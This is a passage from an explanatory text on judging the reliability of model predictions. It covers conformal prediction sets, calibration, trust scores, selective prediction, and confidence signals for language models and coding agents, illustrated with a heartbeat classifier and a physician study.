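2. For each of them, compute 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct label. This is the standard choice for classification, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). Suppose the nine results are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.19, 0.36 and 0.80. The last beat was a bad miss, since its correct label got a probability of only 0.20.
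3. Multiply the number of beats plus one by the coverage, and round up. Here 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the ninth smallest result, 0.80, becomes the threshold.
4. For a new beat, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.80, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the program gives a new beat probabilities of 0.62 for supraventricular, 0.31 for normal, 0.05 for ventricular and 0.02 for fusion, the set is {supraventricular, normal}. For a clearer beat with a probability of 0.97 for normal, the set is {normal}. The physician can treat a larger set as a sign of doubt.

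The guarantee holds if the nine calibration beats and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new beat's result for its correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The set leaves out the correct label only if that result is the largest of the ten, which happens at most one time in ten. This proof doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, though a poor model produces larger sets.

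A target of 90% is too low for this program, which is right 98.3% of the time with a single label. A hospital might want 99.5%, which would require at least 199 calibration beats. With fewer, the rank in step 3 is higher than the number of results, and the method has to include every label.

### What the guarantee averages over

In symbols, the guarantee is P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the set of labels and α is the accepted error rate, here 0.1. The probability is over the random choice of both the new case and the calibration set.

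A hospital normally calibrates once and uses the result for a long time, so it may be stuck with an unlucky calibration set. In the example, coverage falls below 85% if all nine calibration results are among the lowest 85% of possible results. The chance of that is 0.85⁹, or 23%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, found this problem with images of colon tissue. When the target was 90% and each calibration set had ten images, 19% of the sets led to coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared with 200 images. More data can therefore fix the problem, but Kladny and colleagues note that labelled medical data are often scarce.

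A more basic problem is that coverage is an average over new cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. In the heartbeat data, 89.3% of the beats are normal, so a method that always output {normal} would meet an 89% coverage target while missing every abnormal beat.

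A physician who sees {supraventricular, normal} would like to conclude that this beat has a 90% chance of being one of the two. That would require coverage at each input:

P(Y is in C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the data. When the outcome is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, any method that achieves it must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a version that also covers a finite list of labels. With four types of beat and 90% coverage, the sets must contain at least 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 labels on average. A method that ignored the trace, listing all four types nine times in ten and none otherwise,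 would do equally well.

The idea of the proof is to compare two imagined worlds that differ only in the types of beats that have one particular trace. In the first, these beats are nearly always supraventricular. In the second, all four types are equally likely. This exact trace almost certainly doesn't occur in the data, so the data look the same in both worlds, and the method must behave the same way in both. To be right 90% of the time in the second world, its sets for this trace must contain 3.6 of the four types on average. They must therefore be just as large in the first world, where one type would have been enough.

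Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would work, one that provides the chosen coverage, 1 − α, for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to meet it is to demand an average coverage of 1 − αδ. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% of patients, that means 99.5% on average, so the ranges become very wide. They proved that no method can do much better. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome at one input.

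All these results depend on making no assumptions. The second world is strange because a single trace in it behaves unlike its closest neighbours. If similar traces have similar chances of each label, methods that learn from nearby cases can approach the right coverage at each input as the data grow. Stronger assumptions can even give exact guarantees. In Tibshirani and colleagues' example, ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors, the textbook prediction intervals have the right coverage at every input. So the physician can have a well-founded probability for this one beat, but only by assuming something about how beats resemble each other that the data can't fully verify. Comparing a beat with its nearest neighbours relies on the same kind of assumption.

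### Guarantees for chosen groups

Guarantees for groups chosen in advance are stronger than a guarantee about the overall average but weaker than one about every input. The simplest approach is to calibrate separately within each group, but then the groups can't overlap. This is a serious restriction, because a patient can be both over 80 and diabetic.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed it. Their method lets the threshold vary with the input and adjusts it so that coverage is right in all the groups at once. For each group G, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most

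1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(X is in G)),

where n is the size of the calibration set. With five groups, 10,000 calibration cases and a group that makes up 5% of the population, coverage for a 90% target lies between 90% and about 91%. For a group of 0.5%, the upper limit rises to 100%, so its members may get needlessly large sets. A version with some deliberate randomness achieves exactly 90%. The same method can keep its coverage when the mix of patients changes, provided the user specifies in advance which kinds of change to allow for.

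The groups have to be recognizable from the input. A hospital can ask for 90% coverage for patients over 80 if the program's input includes age. It can't use this method to ask for 90% coverage of supraventricular beats, since nobody knows beforehand which beats those are.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues did something similar for predicted probabilities. A model is *multicalibrated* if its predictions are approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, such as all groups defined by a short combination of recorded characteristics. The groups may overlap and needn't match familiar categories such as race or sex. In the loan example, if some simple rule identifies the community's reliable borrowers, the bank can no longer give them the community average.

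The algorithm from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues corrects its predictions repeatedly until they are calibrated for each chosen group. In a first, simple bound on the data it needs, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups takes little extra data. But halving the smallest group size multiplies the bound by 64. They limit the groups to ones that are large and easy to identify because calibration for every possible group would amount to perfect prediction, which nobody can learn from a small sample. If an auditor later finds some people who did better than predicted, those people may have been overlooked, or they may just have been lucky.

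More recent work tries to measure how far a method falls short of coverage at each input. Min (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, divides the shortfall into three parts: errors in estimating the score, the limited size of the calibration set, and a mismatch built into the method. This should help developers choose a remedy, since a larger calibration set won't fix a mismatch. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes with free software for comparing methods on this shortfall. These measurements assess the conformal method as a whole, so a hospital can use them to choose a method, but not to determine whether today's prediction set contains the right label.

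### What a few checked cases show about the model

Conversely, a physician might check some of the program's labels against a reliable diagnosis, find them all correct, and wonder what this shows about the program.

If the program's error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen, independent cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate after a test with no errors, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n for all but small n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true error rate were higher than this bound, a test of n cases would find no errors less than 5% of the time.

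| Cases checked, no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | 3/n | Chance of this result for a program with 1.7% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 84% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 42% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.6% |

For a single correct prediction, the exact upper bound on the error rate is 95%, so one success rules out almost nothing. One failure proves that the program makes mistakes, but its error rate could still be very low. If the physician finds one error among n cases, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

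Random checks are especially weak on rare types of beat. Fifty random beats have a 67% chance of including no fusion beat at all. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate on fusion beats is below 10% would require about 30 of them with no errors, and finding that many would mean going through about 3,750 random beats. Even the published accuracy of 70.4% for fusion beats is based on only about 160 test beats, so its margin of error is roughly seven percentage points either way.

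The rule also assumes that cases are independent, but beats from the same heart are not. If the program can classify one patient's normal beats, it will probably get thousands of them right, so 300 correct beats from one person are closer to one success than to 300. Even if the program worked well for all 47 people in the heartbeat data, and they were a random sample of patients it had never seen, the same rule implies that it could still work badly for about 6% of people.

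The rule's bound applies only to the population from which the cases were drawn at random, so hand-picked cases can't bound the overall error rate. A developer who checks 300 typical normal beats and finds no errors has bounded the error rate only on typical normal beats. The program has roughly a 30% chance of passing that test, which includes none of the supraventricular beats, 29.5% of which it gets wrong. If the person choosing the cases has already seen the results and leaves out the failures, there is no bound at all. Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. A physician who checks only beats that look odd will find a much higher error rate than the program's overall rate.

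Deliberate selection is fine if the tester records how it was done and corrects for it. The tester can draw the same number of beats at random from each type, so that the rare types are tested properly, and then weight each type's result by how common the type is. Weighting raises the average of the program's four accuracies from 84% to 98.3%.

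## How to check whether one prediction can be relied on

A physician can gather evidence about whether a program has labelled one heartbeat correctly, but can't measure the chance that the label is wrong. Starting with the easiest check, the physician reads the program's confidence score, compares the beat with the training data, and edits the beat to see whether the label changes. Each check catches some errors and misses others. The physician then accepts the label, looks for more information, or sets the label aside.

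### Read the confidence score

To estimate the chance that this label is right, the physician needs the score the program gave it and a record of how often labels with similar scores were right for patients like this one. If the score is 0.95 but labels with scores around 0.95 were right only 88% of the time on this ward, 88% is the better estimate. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) point out in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that raw scores are often badly calibrated, and that a higher score doesn't always mean a better chance of being right.

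Researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Recalibration converts raw scores into realistic probabilities but usually leaves their order unchanged. A hospital can therefore use it to correct scores that are consistently too high, but not to separate right labels from wrong ones that score just as high.

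This step misses every wrong label that has a high score. It can also mislead if the patient differs from those in the record, for example because a new recorder produces noisier traces. A conformal prediction set can replace the score, but it has the same two weaknesses.

### Compare the input with the training data

The next step is to check whether the program has learned from beats like this one, and what labels those beats had. Suresh and colleagues built a display for this, using a method from a 1999 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues.

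1. Run every training beat through the network and record the activity of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. This turns each beat into a list of 32 numbers.
2. Do the same for the new beat.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance between the new beat's list u and each training beat's list v, which is √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (u₃₂ − v₃₂)²).
4. Show the 50 training beats with the smallest distances, the new beat's nearest neighbours.

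Two beats of the same type can differ at many points of the trace, so comparing raw traces may miss important similarities. The 32 numbers reflect features that the network learned to use to distinguish the types.

The physician sees a bar chart of the neighbours' labels and a row of 50 dots, coloured by label and ordered from most to least similar. The physician can select some of the dots to overlay those beats' traces. If 45 neighbours are normal, "normal" is a safer label than if only 25 are. With 40 normal and 10 fusion neighbours, "normal" looks weaker if the 10 fusion beats are the closest. If the overlaid traces nearly form a single line that resembles the new beat, the training data probably cover such beats well. If they scatter, either the data contain few beats like this one or the network has learned the wrong features.

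In one of the paper's examples, 30 of the 50 neighbouring beats are supraventricular and 20 are normal. The program's output favours supraventricular, but 30 out of 50 doesn't necessarily mean a 60% chance of being right. Of the 15 nearest neighbours, 12 are supraventricular (80%), compared with 18 of the other 35 (about half).

The traces help to explain the split. Part of the doubt comes from the three normal beats in the closest group, which have much the same shape as the supraventricular ones. The 15 most distant neighbours mostly share a pattern as well, but with a higher T wave (another bump in the trace). The physician can then check whether the patient's beat has a significant T wave. A clearly low T wave is a reason to accept "supraventricular". If it's hard to tell, the physician can ask a colleague or order a test. A confidence score of 0.6 would have conveyed the doubt without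 suggesting what to check.

The display has several limitations. It always shows 50 neighbours in order of similarity, but omits their distances because Suresh and colleagues thought these would mean nothing to physicians. Even a beat unlike anything in the training data therefore gets 50 neighbours, and the physician has to notice that they don't resemble it. The display also relies on the network's own measure of similarity. If the network hasn't learned to distinguish two types of beat, it will place them close together and the neighbours may look reassuring. This is most likely for rare types, such as fusion beats, of which the training data contain only about 650.

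Agreement between the score and the neighbours is also weaker evidence than it seems. The network computes its probabilities from the same 32 numbers that determine the neighbours, so a mistake in those numbers affects both.

### The trust score

Jiang and colleagues' *trust score* automates part of this comparison. It starts by discarding outliers, the training examples of each class that lie in the sparsest regions. It then measures how far the new input is from the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and from the nearest example of any other class:

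trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

Suppose the program labels a beat supraventricular, and the beat is 2 units from the nearest supraventricular beat, 3 units from the nearest normal one, and further from all other types. Its trust score is 3/2 = 1.5. If the program had labelled the same beat normal, the score would be 2/3, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means that the beat is closer to another class than to the predicted one, which is a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

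Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five standard datasets with three types of classifier. It identified both correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence scores. In a test on handwritten digits, the score's advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. It offered little or no improvement on larger image datasets, and the result was essentially negative on one with 100 classes of small photographs. A hospital would have to test the score on heartbeat data before relying on it.

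They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high enough score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for those inputs. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes when the trace doesn't contain enough information, and the trust score can't detect these mistakes. Because the score is a ratio, distances of 30 and 20 give the same score as 3 and 2, so it also can't show that an input is far from everything. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a later method that combines an input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class with the classifier's own probabilities.

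### Edit the input

Neighbours show which heartbeats the program treats as similar, and a physician can also edit a beat to see what the program responds to. With the editor that Suresh and colleagues designed with a cardiologist, the physician can amplify, dampen, stretch or compress the whole beat or a selected part of it. The program then processes the edited beat and displays its 50 neighbours in a new row, with lines linking neighbours that appear in both rows.

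Slightly amplifying a normal beat shouldn't change its label. If it turns the label into "ventricular", the original label was fragile and the physician should be wary of it. Stretching a supraventricular beat, however, should shift its neighbours towards normal, because narrowness is one sign of a supraventricular beat. In the paper's example it did, which suggests that the program was using a medically sensible feature. If nothing had changed, the program would probably have been relying on something else.

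The edits have to suit the data. For text, a user might replace words with synonyms. For simple drawings, Suresh and colleagues built a prototype that lets the user erase lines. Erasing the inner rings of a drawn onion changed nearly all its neighbours to blueberries, so the model seems to have learned to associate inner circles with onions.

A label that survives every small edit can still be wrong, because the program may mislabel a whole region of similar beats. Testing edits that should change the label is only reliable if the physician is right about which edits those are. One participant in the heartbeat study thought narrowness was a sign of a ventricular beat. The participant stretched the beat, saw the neighbours turn normal, and became more confident in the label "ventricular". But ventricular beats are typically broad, as another participant said, so correctly predicting the program's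 response didn't make the diagnosis right.

Edits can also create traces that no heart would produce, and users can learn little about the real beat from the program's response to them. Participants sometimes expected an edit to produce an arrhythmia, but the neighbours became more normal instead. Suresh and colleagues think this happened because the network had learned the rare types only coarsely. Other participants couldn't think of anything to test. Algorithms can search for the smallest change that flips a label, which would give users a starting point, but these changes may also be unrealistic.

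### Accept, look further or withhold

The physician has good reason to accept the label if the score is high and well calibrated, the neighbours resemble the beat and share its label, and the edits have the expected effects. If the checks conflict, it helps to work out what evidence would resolve the conflict, such as a longer strip of beats. If none is available, the physician can diagnose the patient without the label.

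A system can also make part of this decision itself by withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong. This is called *selective prediction*. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should refuse to decide. In the usual definition, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents it, the system has a predictor f and a selector g, where g(x) = 1 means "answer" and g(x) = 0 means "withhold". Two quantities describe how well it works:

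- share answered = P(g(X) = 1)
- error among answered cases = P(f(X) ≠ Y | g(X) = 1)

Researchers often call the share answered "coverage", a word that means something else in conformal prediction.

Most selectors answer when the confidence score is at least some threshold t. Raising t step by step gives a curve of error against the share of cases answered. Error falls as the system answers fewer cases if the scores are informative, and stays roughly flat if they are random. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, and by the error when the system answers 80% or 90% of cases.

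The table shows invented results for 1,000 heartbeats, but the overall error rate of 1.7% is the program's real one. A physician reviews every withheld beat and always gets it right. The last column counts each undetected error as equal to 20 reviews.

| Threshold | Beats answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Beats reviewed | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% | 0 | 340 |
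| 0.80 | 980 | 11 | 1.1% | 20 | 240 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 7 | 0.7% | 50 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 900 | 4 | 0.4% | 100 | 180 |
| 0.999 | 700 | 2 | 0.3% | 300 | 340 |

A hospital that wants an error rate below 1% with as few reviews as possible would choose a threshold of 0.95, while one that wants the lowest total cost would choose 0.99. A review is worth its cost if the chance of error is above 1/20, or 5%. The 50 beats between 0.95 and 0.99 are worth reviewing because they contain 3 errors (6%), but the 200 beats between 0.99 and 0.999 are not, because they contain only 2 (1%).

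*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. A correct answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and withholding earns nothing. The average is

share answered × (1 − error among answered cases − τ),

so answering pays only if more than a share τ of the answers are right. The 20-to-1 cost in the heartbeat example corresponds to τ = 0.95.

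The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of labelled beats and check it on another. Even then, the estimated error rate is imprecise when there are few errors. For example, four errors in 900 beats are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 1.1%. Errors with the highest scores will also remain unless the threshold is set above those scores.

### Confidence scores for language models

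A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so it is less obvious where its confidence score should come from. The easiest way to get a score is to ask the model for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer to each, with the probability that it was right. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

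They graded the probabilities by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 from guessing. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

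The guessing baseline of 0.1875 is easy to beat, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.173 by claiming certainty every time and 0.143 by always stating 82.7%. Its score of 0.103 is better than both, so its stated confidence did help to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A score above 0.1875 doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence is useless. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would score 0.24, so if a model with the same accuracy scored 0.20, its stated confidence would still provide some useful information.

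Newer models aren't always better calibrated. Flash-Lite, for example, was among the more recent models in the test. In a different task, judging whether a text is faithful to its source, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence better than their predecessors' verdicts did. The newer models were more consistent in this sense, but their verdicts could still be wrong.

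The confidence a small model states can be a much worse guide to whether its answer is right. According to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a language model that runs on Apple devices stated about 99% confidence on average. A classifier using only features visible to the user could barely distinguish the model's confident errors from its correct answers (AUROC 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). Asking the same question several times was the only reliable way to separate right answers from wrong ones.

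The model can also judge its own finished answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared this with a score based on the average probability of the answer's words. On school science questions, error for Qwen-7B, a small model, fell from 36.9% to 27.1% when it answered 80% of the questions. If users would accept at most 10% errors, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions instead of 0.9%. The gain was much smaller on questions designed around common misconceptions, where adding up the words' log-probabilities worked better.

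### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time it receives the same question, most of those answers must be wrong. Comparing them word by word would overstate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by measuring disagreement in meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

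1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Compute the *semantic entropy*, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers with that meaning.

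In one of their examples, the question is what the drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is the protein variant KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the semantic entropy would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.3, if all ten differed.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. The same calculation on exact wordings reached 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.70. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. It also depends on how the second model groups answers by meaning. In one case, that model treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, which made a correct answer look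 doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect *confabulations*, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They did not design it to catch errors that a model repeats consistently, such as a common misconception it learned from its training data.

### Probes that read internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's output is right. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer and converts the result into a probability. People train the weights on outputs they know to be right or wrong. Running a trained probe takes very little computation, because the model has already computed the numbers the probe uses.

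In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each of these items in thousands of long answers as supported or not, then trained the probes on the labels. For the model Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, reached 0.71. The probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics, which they had not been trained to do.

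However, the labels contained mistakes. In a check of 50 items, a person agreed with Claude's label 84% of the time, and in a separate test, the labelling process missed about a fifth of the planted errors. The probes may therefore have learned some of the labeller's mistakes. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots usually don't have.

Probes clearly outperform semantic entropy on questions about popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, but only 0.58 for semantic entropy. The models gave wrong answers almost as consistently as right ones.

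### Long answers and work by agents

A single score is of little use for a long answer that is mostly right but contains a few wrong statements. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of the answers. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

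It is hard to find the wrong items within one answer. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where every item in a long output has exactly one correct value. Confidence scores largely failed to distinguish correct single items, such as one entry in a matrix, from incorrect ones, even when they worked for whole lines. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, made the models more accurate but their confidence scores worse at separating right from wrong.

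Amit and colleagues also distinguish between ranking items across many answers and ranking them within one. A model can rank items well across answers by giving higher scores to everything in its answers to easy questions. Someone deciding which parts of a single answer to check needs a good ranking within that answer, so an AUROC pooled over many answers may be too optimistic for them.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are even harder to check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks and asked a second agent built on the same model to estimate the chance of success. The second agent made its estimate before the work began, during the work, or after seeing the finished code.

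| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after the work, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were heavily overconfident. Their estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better when made before the work than after it, perhaps because plausible-looking code is persuasive. But with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. During the work, confidence usually fell for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it did so by lowering all the estimates, which recalibration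 could have done with less computation.

Researchers have tried to get better signals from an agent's whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses features such as how uncertain the agent was in its early steps and how its confidence changed from step to step. On three benchmarks that use Bash, SQL and Python, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success better from the agent's internal activity than from signals in its text (*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*). Their models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well this result carries over to the strongest agents.

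*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to state its confidence by rewarding estimates that matched the eventual outcome. The estimates became useful early in a task, without reducing the agent's success. But the improvement came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, rather than which attempts, so low confidence in a single case reflects the model's weakness on that task. The agent's confidence would do little to show which of two attempts at the same task to use.

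### Errors that pass every check

Suppose a supraventricular beat has an almost normal shape, and the main sign of a problem is that it came early. The program doesn't receive the surrounding beats, which would show this, and it outputs "normal" with a score of 0.995. Labels with such scores are nearly always right, so checking calibration doesn't reveal the error. All 50 neighbours are normal and look just like the new beat, and the trust score is high. Small edits don't change the label, and larger ones have the effects the physician expects for a normal beat. With a threshold of 0.99, the system accepts the wrong label, even though every check worked as intended.

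A language model can repeat the same wrong answer, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee that they are right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 16 times and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when they were self-consistent. A probe trained on the same kind of questions dropped less, from 0.92 to 0.79. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more, so checking for agreement would miss a larger share of their errors.

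Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, leaving everything else about each model unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so it is still useful overall. But when a reasoning model makes a mistake, repeating the question is less likely to reveal it.

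Confidence scores didn't compensate for this. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting repeated answers by confidence, on eight models and five sets of questions, and none reliably beat a simple majority vote. For one model, a high probability for the words of the answer indicated a correct answer when reasoning was off but an error when it was on. Anyone relying on such a score therefore has to recalibrate it whenever the model's settings change.

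A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first one's answer, and combined probes on both. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. But models can also make the same mistakes. Before the coding tasks began, Kaddour and colleagues' three models predicted whether an attempt would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

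The most reliable check is evidence that doesn't come from a model. The physician can look at the whole strip of beats, a reader can find the original source of a claim, and a programmer can run tests that the agent didn't write. Because these checks take time, people tend to save them for doubtful cases, where these errors don't appear. It therefore makes sense to check every output where a mistake would be serious, however confident the system is, and a random sample of the other accepted outputs. The sample has to be fairly large. In the invented example with a threshold of 0.99, rechecking 100 of the 900 accepted beats would have only a 38% chance of catching at least one of the four errors.

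## Whether people judge single predictions better with these aids

A physician may find a display of similar heartbeats helpful, yet accept the same wrong labels as before. To learn whether the display helps people judge predictions, researchers have to show them both right and wrong predictions and record which ones they accept.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a model's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Two rates describe it:

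- a = share of correct predictions that the person accepts
- b = share of incorrect predictions that the person accepts

The difference, a − b, measures how well the person tells correct predictions from incorrect ones. It is 1 for someone who accepts every correct prediction and no incorrect one, and 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin. A negative value means the person accepts incorrect predictions at a higher rate than correct ones.

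*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) proposes a measure with two dimensions. It helps to report both the rate at which people accept correct predictions and the rate at which they accept incorrect ones, because the difference between the two can hide how many errors they accept. Someone who accepts 90% of correct and 70% of incorrect predictions has the same difference, 0.2, as someone who accepts 30% and 10%, but accepts seven times as many incorrect predictions.

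The accuracy of the person and the model together can't replace this measure. For a yes-or-no decision, it equals

r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b),

where r is the share of predictions that are right. Suppose a yes-or-no model is right 98.3% of the time, like the heartbeat program. People who accept everything will be 98.3% accurate, with a difference of 0. People who accept 95% of the correct predictions and 20% of the incorrect ones have a difference of 0.75, but they will be only 94.7% accurate. Accuracy matters more to the patient, but it can rise just because people defer to a good model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern throughout the earlier studies they reviewed. When people had to predict someone's income bracket, for example, they were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 75% of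 the time.

Asking people how much they trust the model doesn't work either. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted which university students would drop out, with advice from an AI system. The correlation between the trust people reported and how often they agreed with the advice was 0.25, so reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that people judged the predictions well, because agreement includes accepting bad advice.

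A weakness of the difference a − b is that it grades reliance by its outcome rather than by the person's strategy, a distinction that *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) draws. It therefore counts against a physician who doesn't accept a doubtful label that turns out to be right, even if ordering another test was sensible. This kind of bad luck averages out over many cases, but a dozen is too few.

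### The physician study

Suresh and colleagues tested their displays on 11 physicians and 3 fourth-year medical students, whom they recruited through personal and professional contacts. Each participant judged heartbeats with three displays. One showed the program's label, its probability and the parts of the trace that LIME scored as most important, and another showed the beat's nearest neighbours. Participants used these two in random order before the third, which combined the neighbours with the editor for changing the beat.

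Each display came with 12 beats, three of each type, and the program had mislabelled four of the 12. Suresh and colleagues picked errors typical of the program, so several were on supraventricular beats and none were on normal ones. They asked participants to imagine that their workplace had adopted the program, told them its overall performance was high, and had them think aloud over a video call. They also presented each display as using a separate model, so that impressions of one display would be less likely to affect impressions of the next.

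The table gives the average share of labels that participants accepted, with the standard deviation across participants in brackets.

| Display | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights and probability | 0.64 (0.20) | 0.73 (0.23) | −0.09 |
| Neighbours | 0.70 (0.16) | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.22 |
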